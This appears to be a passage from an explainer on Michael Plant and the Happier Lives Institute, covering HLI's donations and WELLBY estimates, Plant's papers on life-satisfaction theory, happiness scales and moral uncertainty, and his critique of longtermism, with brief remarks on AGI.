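The authors say their sample is neither large nor representative. HLI looked for the most cost-effective charities, while the other evaluators mostly studied British charities that had asked for an evaluation or were convenient to study. The gaps within each evaluator's results are smaller, from 5-fold to 44-fold.

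The figure of 142 also depends on how you take the average, because a few very expensive charities dominate the average cost per WELLBY. If you instead split $1,000 equally among the British programmes, the chapter's figures imply about 3.8 WELLBYs, compared with 63 if you split it among the top five, which is still a 17-fold difference.

Plant had hoped billionaires would get in touch. In the Happier Lives Institute's *One year on* (2026), he reports "a trickle of donations, not a flood", but says people began to take the work more seriously. The UK Treasury invited HLI to advise on updating its guidance on wellbeing in policy appraisal. Plant's appearance on Sam Harris's podcast probably raised almost $100,000 for the recommended charities. HLI also advised High Impact Athletes on a fundraising partnership with the fitness race Hyrox.

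Plant expected objections but heard very few, though three of the charities complained. He has since raised his estimate of how much better the best charities are than typical ones in rich countries, from about 150 times to about 1,000, and says that the lack of serious criticism has made him more confident. That lack is weak evidence, since few people are likely to have checked the calculations. HLI's current comparison includes 18 charities and programmes in rich countries. If Pure Earth is 1,000 times better than a typical rich-country charity, the typical charity must produce about 0.1 WELLBYs per $1,000, but 15 of those 18 produce more than that. Plant could still be right if the charities that get evaluated are unusually good.

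### Money in, money moved

HLI is small. According to the Happier Lives Institute's annual review, it spent $525,201 in 2025, of which $417,200 went on about six full-time staff and contractors. It counts $2,523,865 of donations as influenced by its work that year, compared with about $400,000 in each of 2022 and 2023:

- $148,650 that donors gave through HLI
- $445,491 that charities received directly and attributed to HLI
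- $1,929,724 that came through partner organisations

The largest source was the Bloom Wellbeing Fund, with $779,000. HLI set up Bloom at a donor's request at the end of 2023 to distribute $2 million over two years. Bloom also pays HLI for research and advice on its grants.

HLI estimates that its own spending produced 121 WELLBYs per $1,000 in 2025, three times as many as a donation to its top charities. To get this figure, it assumes that without its research donors would have given the same money to GiveDirectly, at 8 WELLBYs per $1,000. A $1,000 donation to StrongMinds therefore counts as 40 − 8 = 32 extra WELLBYs. Adding up the extra WELLBYs for every charity gives 63,420, and dividing by what HLI spent gives the result:

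63,420 ÷ $525,201 × 1,000 ≈ 121

The figure depends heavily on the assumption about GiveDirectly. If half the extra WELLBYs would have happened anyway, because some donors would have found the same charities without HLI, it drops to about 60. HLI admits that it doesn't know what donors would have done, and plans to start asking them. It also says the figure could be too low, since some donors would otherwise have chosen charities worse than GiveDirectly, and others follow HLI's advice without telling anyone.

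On 1 December 2025 HLI launched the Happier Lives Fund for donors who want to support all its recommended charities at once. The fund sends 90% of each donation to the charities and keeps 10% for HLI's research and running costs. It raised $72,586 in its first month, and HLI reported a total of $116,000 in its next update. HLI is holding Friendship Bench's share for a special grant to test and improve its programme, partly because of cuts to American aid.

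For 2026, the Happier Lives Institute planned to research palliative care and violence against women and girls, and to take a new look at bednets. It also wanted to settle how to discount future benefits and how to convert income into WELLBYs, two of the problems that the Giving What We Can review had prompted it to work on. StrongMinds planned a new randomised trial that year, which HLI hopes to use in 2027. Plant still leads HLI as its Founder and Director.

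## What has he published since the doctorate, and what does he say about longtermism and AI?

Plant had joined Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre by August 2023. That month the journal *Utilitas* published his review of *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, and listed the centre as his affiliation. CNBC called him a postdoctoral research fellow there in 2025, and the centre now lists him as a Research Fellow. Most of his papers examine assumptions that HLI's figures depend on. He also plans a book, *Taking Happiness Seriously*.

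### Is life satisfaction what matters?

In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) argues that wellbeing cannot ultimately be life satisfaction. HLI measures most of its charities by life satisfaction, and the British Treasury treats it as the main measure of wellbeing.

Philosophers usually recognise three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists say it is happiness, and desire theorists say it is getting what you want. Objective list theorists say that several things, such as knowledge, love and friendship, are good for you whether or not you think so. A few philosophers, most prominently L. W. Sumner, propose a fourth, on which your life goes well if you judge that it does.

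Plant thinks the life satisfaction theory of wellbeing is a form of desire theory. He argues that its defenders can't say being satisfied with your life matters because it feels good, since every other good feeling would then matter too, and they would be hedonists. They have to say that you are the authority on how your life is going. But to judge that, Plant says, you have to compare how your life is going with how you want it to go. Derek Parfit had already described such a view, the global desire theory, which counts only your desires about your life as a whole.

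Parfit used an addiction to explain why someone might want to ignore the other desires. Suppose you wake up every morning craving a drug and have a lifetime's supply. Neither the craving nor the injection feels good or bad. If every satisfied desire improves your life, the addiction is good for you, because it gives you an extra desire to satisfy each day. The global theory avoids this result, since you presumably don't want to live as an addict.

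The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes satisfying a desire, which means getting what you want, from life satisfaction, which means only thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that some desire theories also count only what people believe they are getting. And Sumner does not rely on belief alone, because he denies that someone is doing well if they are satisfied only because they don't know their partner is unfaithful.

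Plant thinks the theory makes wellbeing too whimsical. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy, which you have. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. By the theory's standard, your life has gone from as good as possible to as bad as possible overnight, though only your opinion has changed. You could also have the best possible life just by deciding that you already have it, without finding a better job or falling in love.

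Most people can't change their standards at will, so a defender might count only sincere judgements. Plant asks us to imagine a gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong and cannot shake the belief, though he would like to. If only his sincere judgement counts, his life is going badly by a standard he wishes he didn't have, and it is hard to see how that makes him the authority on how well his life is going. Sincerity also doesn't rule out silly standards, since someone might sincerely believe that his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

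The theory also leaves out too many creatures. If you set your dog on fire, it howls and suffers, but it has no opinion of its life as a whole, so on this theory nothing has got worse for it. The same goes for babies. Sumner says that any creature able to feel pleasure and pain has wellbeing, but judging a whole life takes much more thought than feeling pain. Plant suggests recognising yourself in a mirror as a rough test of the self-awareness required. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed it, while giant pandas and sea lions have failed. It doesn't help to ask what the dog would think of its life if it were clever enough, because you could ask the same about Mount Everest. (Plant suggests it might enjoy being the biggest mountain but dislike the climbers.)

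A natural compromise is to count happiness for every creature that can feel, and life satisfaction as well for those capable of it. Plant objects that this gives up the idea that people decide what is good for them. That is a problem for anyone drawn to life satisfaction by that idea, but an objective list theorist could still include life satisfaction on the list with happiness. The paper's case is therefore stronger against the view that life satisfaction is all of wellbeing than against the view that it is one part.

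Plant would keep using life satisfaction scores until researchers have something better. He thinks aiming at happiness instead might well lead to different policies, but he knew of no analysis of whether it would.

### Is one person's seven the same as another's?

In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) returns to the assumption behind the WELLBY that one point means the same change for everyone. For this to hold, the scale must be linear, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big a change in feeling as going from 6 to 7. It must also be comparable, so that your 7 means the same as mine and as your own 7 ten years ago.

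Plant compares the scales to measuring sticks, which should be straight and of equal length. Random errors don't matter much, because they cancel out in a large survey. But if Finns tend to say 7 when other people who feel the same would say 6, surveying more Finns won't correct the difference.

Plant argues that people have reason to use happiness scales correctly. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as a cooperative activity, and the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Someone rating their happiness has a similar problem, because to be understood they have to guess how everyone else uses the scale. Plant thinks the obvious guess is that the steps are equal and the ends are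 the realistic limits of human happiness. A person who privately used a logarithmic scale, like the Richter scale, would mislead the interviewer. Plant thinks people pick up the usual convention as they pick up the rest of the language, without consciously reasoning it out.

Several studies fit his account of linearity:

- People marked their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". The marks correlated at 0.8 with their measured height, and the relationship was close to a straight line.
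- People placed six phrases, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and spaced them roughly evenly.
- People reported their mood twice, a week apart, and the answers changed by about as much for happy people as for unhappy ones. If a point near the top stood for a far bigger change in feeling, scores up there should hardly move.

Each study supports the conclusion only with further assumptions. One is about height rather than feelings. The even spacing in another shows how people match words to numbers, which may not be how they match feelings to numbers. The third assumes that happy people's moods vary as much as unhappy people's. Still, it would be surprising to see all these results if people used wildly distorted scales. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang have argued that a strongly non-linear scale could reverse well-known findings, such as the link between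 income and happiness. Plant replies that Bond and Lang gave no evidence that people use such a scale.

People might also change their scale over time. If a man reports 8, becomes disabled, and reports 8 again two years later, he may have adapted, or he may have lowered his idea of a 10. Plant notes that reported wellbeing recovers fully after bereavement but only partly after unemployment or disability, which looks more like real adaptation than a general habit of moving the scale. Caspar Kaiser, who now chairs HLI's trustees, found that about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their life had got better or worse since last year while their scores implied the opposite. Even when he assumed the worst case, that shifting scales caused all of these contradictions, no standard finding changed direction.

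To compare how different people use a scale, researchers ask everyone to rate the same imaginary life, such as that of John, a 63-year-old widower with heart trouble, regular visits from his grandchildren and little spare money. If everyone imagines John's life in the same way, differences in their ratings come from how they use the scale, and researchers can correct for them. In one European study, this correction moved Denmark from first to third and changed countries' scores by an average of about 0.2 on a five-point scale. In another study, women went from slightly more satisfied than men (2.95 against 2.93) to slightly less (2.91 against 2.93). Plant takes these results as the worst case. He doubts the method itself, because about 30% of Germans thought John was satisfied and 20% thought he was dissatisfied, so they may have disagreed about John's life rather than used the scale differently.

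Plant concludes that, for now, it is reasonable to assume one point means the same for everyone. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, who ran a pilot survey of 128 people for HLI with Plant supervising, call the evidence for this "critically scarce". Much of it concerns whether a finding changes direction, while HLI needs to know the size of an effect. Plant says he would ideally have tested whether dropping the assumption changes which policies come first, but too few people had worked out priorities in WELLBYs. A small bias probably wouldn't overturn a fivefold gap between therapy and cash, but it could easily reorder two charities at 40 and 49 WELLBYs per $1,000.

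### Dividing a donation between moral theories

Better measurement won't settle whether death is bad for the person who dies, or whether it is good to create happy people. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) consider what a donor should do while she remains unsure. Their example is Jane, who is torn between two moral theories that favour different charities.

Suppose Jane has $1,000 to donate. She is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Harry Lloyd uses this split in the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Many people would think it sensible for her to give $600 to global health and $400 to future generations. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, the three philosophers say that donors already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, but that no existing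 account of moral uncertainty supports it.

If Jane simply follows the theory she finds most likely, global health gets everything. The standard method among philosophers is to work out how good each option is according to each theory, and weight the answers by how likely each theory is to be true. Say the first theory values a dollar for global health at 1 unit, the second values a dollar for future generations at 1,000, and neither sees any value in the other's charity. Then:

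global health: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units per dollar

future generations: 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 units per dollar

Future generations now get everything, and they still would if Jane's confidence in the second theory fell to 1%, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 0.99 for global health.

The paper instead treats the choice as a bargain between the theories, which in a case like Jane's leads back to the 60/40 split. Bargaining can also find an option that is better than a split on both theories. Suppose that, on each theory, a third charity is 80% as good as that theory's best charity. If Jane splits her money, her donation does $600 worth of good on the first theory and $400 worth on the second. If she gives it all to the third charity, it does $800 worth on both.

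The disagreement is over how much the stakes should matter. If future generations might matter a thousand times more, $400 seems too little. But if the stakes determine where the money goes, Jane could end up giving all of hers according to a theory she barely believes, because the stakes it implies are large enough. *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier Happier Lives Institute essay on bargaining, says the standard method seems to push effective altruists towards a "fanatical" form of longtermism, while bargaining would justify spreading their money around.

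### Does it matter if happy people never exist?

In 2019 a forum user, Max, commented on the Happier Lives Institute's launch post that preventing human extinction looked like a reasonable way to increase happiness, and asked why HLI wasn't trying to do that. Plant replied that he was sympathetic to person-affecting views but "still a bit unsure". He added that not everyone else at HLI shared them, and that he had left the subject out of the post partly because it would confuse most readers.

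Max then argued that if we can greatly affect how many people will ever live, a totalist should work on that, however we define or measure wellbeing. Plant agreed that a new measure probably wouldn't change a totalist's priorities, given some plausible assumptions about the facts. But he thought even a totalist might want to fund research on making future lives better, once further spending on extinction risks achieved less.

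He returned to population ethics in the Happier Lives Institute's *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* (2022). Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, divides its money between "worldviews" it finds plausible, including one that prioritises the long term. Plant reviewed its framework for global health, which trades off years of healthy life against income. He noticed that the funder used life satisfaction data to justify its assumptions about income, though its co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, had called life satisfaction "sort of a random subjective question".

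One of Plant's examples uses research for GiveWell, which suggested that for every two lives its charities save, about one fewer child is born, because parents have fewer children when more survive. For a totalist, this roughly halves the value of saving lives, but on a person-affecting view it makes no difference. A funder that ignores the missing births has therefore taken a side, perhaps without meaning to. But the calculation covers only one generation. Some of the children saved will have children, so over a longer period a totalist might value saving lives more than before. This strengthens Plant's argument that the value of saving lives depends on population ethics.

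He counted 18 possible worldviews by combining three theories of wellbeing, three of the badness of death and two of population ethics. He recommended starting with four, and said he would understand if Open Philanthropy left population ethics for later.

### Sitting out the expedition

Plant's fullest statement on longtermism is his Utilitas review of MacAskill's book. MacAskill relies on three premises that he presents as simple and not especially controversial: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. Plant enjoyed the book and found it moving in places, but was not persuaded.

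Plant first questions the logic of MacAskill's argument for longtermism. He points out that philosophers also count, that there could be many of them, and that we can improve their lives, but nobody would conclude that "philosopherism" is a key moral priority. Plant says MacAskill needs to show that future people matter more than the alternatives, but never makes the comparison.

Plant's main objection to longtermism is that, strictly speaking, we cannot improve the far future for anyone in particular. Someone on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, but most people of the far future may never exist, and it is less clear that we can benefit or harm them. Our choices also affect who is born. If one policy leads to Angela being born and another leads to Bob, choosing Bob's policy cannot make Angela's life better, and Plant doesn't think it benefits Bob to exist.

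Longtermists can reasonably reply that, by the same reasoning, it would be fine to bury landmines set to explode in 200 years, as long as doing so also changed who was born, and few people would accept that. Plant himself had mentioned a view that avoids this conclusion in 2019. On this "wide" person-affecting view, we should care how well future lives go, whoever ends up living them, just as parents can care about the happiness of a child they haven't yet conceived. It is then still worth preventing a permanent dictatorship or a ruined climate. MacAskill makes the similar point in the book that people who see no value in adding happy lives can still want the future to be good, even if they care less about how long it lasts. Plant's objection weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for improving the future.

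MacAskill avoids the problem by accepting a view very close to totalism. But totalism implies the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Plant says many philosophers still reject totalism for this reason, and that MacAskill should have warned readers without a philosophical background more clearly.

He also doubts that we can steer the far future at all. MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant suspects that others would have had the same ideas. Even if the abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, which Plant considers generous, that is far less than a million years. He calls longtermism "altruism for megalomaniacs" and compares MacAskill to a cheerful Victorian explorer inviting him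 to look for El Dorado, an invitation he declines.

The slavery example is less relevant to extinction, because extinction would be permanent whatever happened to earlier reform movements. The difficulty with extinction is knowing whether a particular project makes it any less likely.

### What he says about AI

Plant discusses AI in the review because MacAskill suggests that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), may make this an unusually important time. Plant says this "sounds worryingly like special pleading", since people may always think their own time is special, and he doubts that our period is uniquely pivotal.

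But Plant takes concern about AI seriously. He lists AGI with pandemics and war among the things "we already have reason to care about", and adds that since the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, it seems "a very present concern". He argues that nobody needs longtermism to worry about these things, though he accepts that it might give us more reason to care. A longtermist could agree with his list and still want to spend far more on it. His two remarks about AGI are compatible, because something can be urgent for people alive now without determining what happens over the next million years. There is still some tension between them, since if AGI could kill everyone, that would be a fairly good reason to think this time is special.

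Plant discussed AI again in December 2025 in *How to Do the Most Good*, an episode of Sam Harris' podcast Making Sense. The published summary lists AI's possible effects on human flourishing and "the meaning crisis in a post-work future" among the topics, but doesn't give Plant's views on either.
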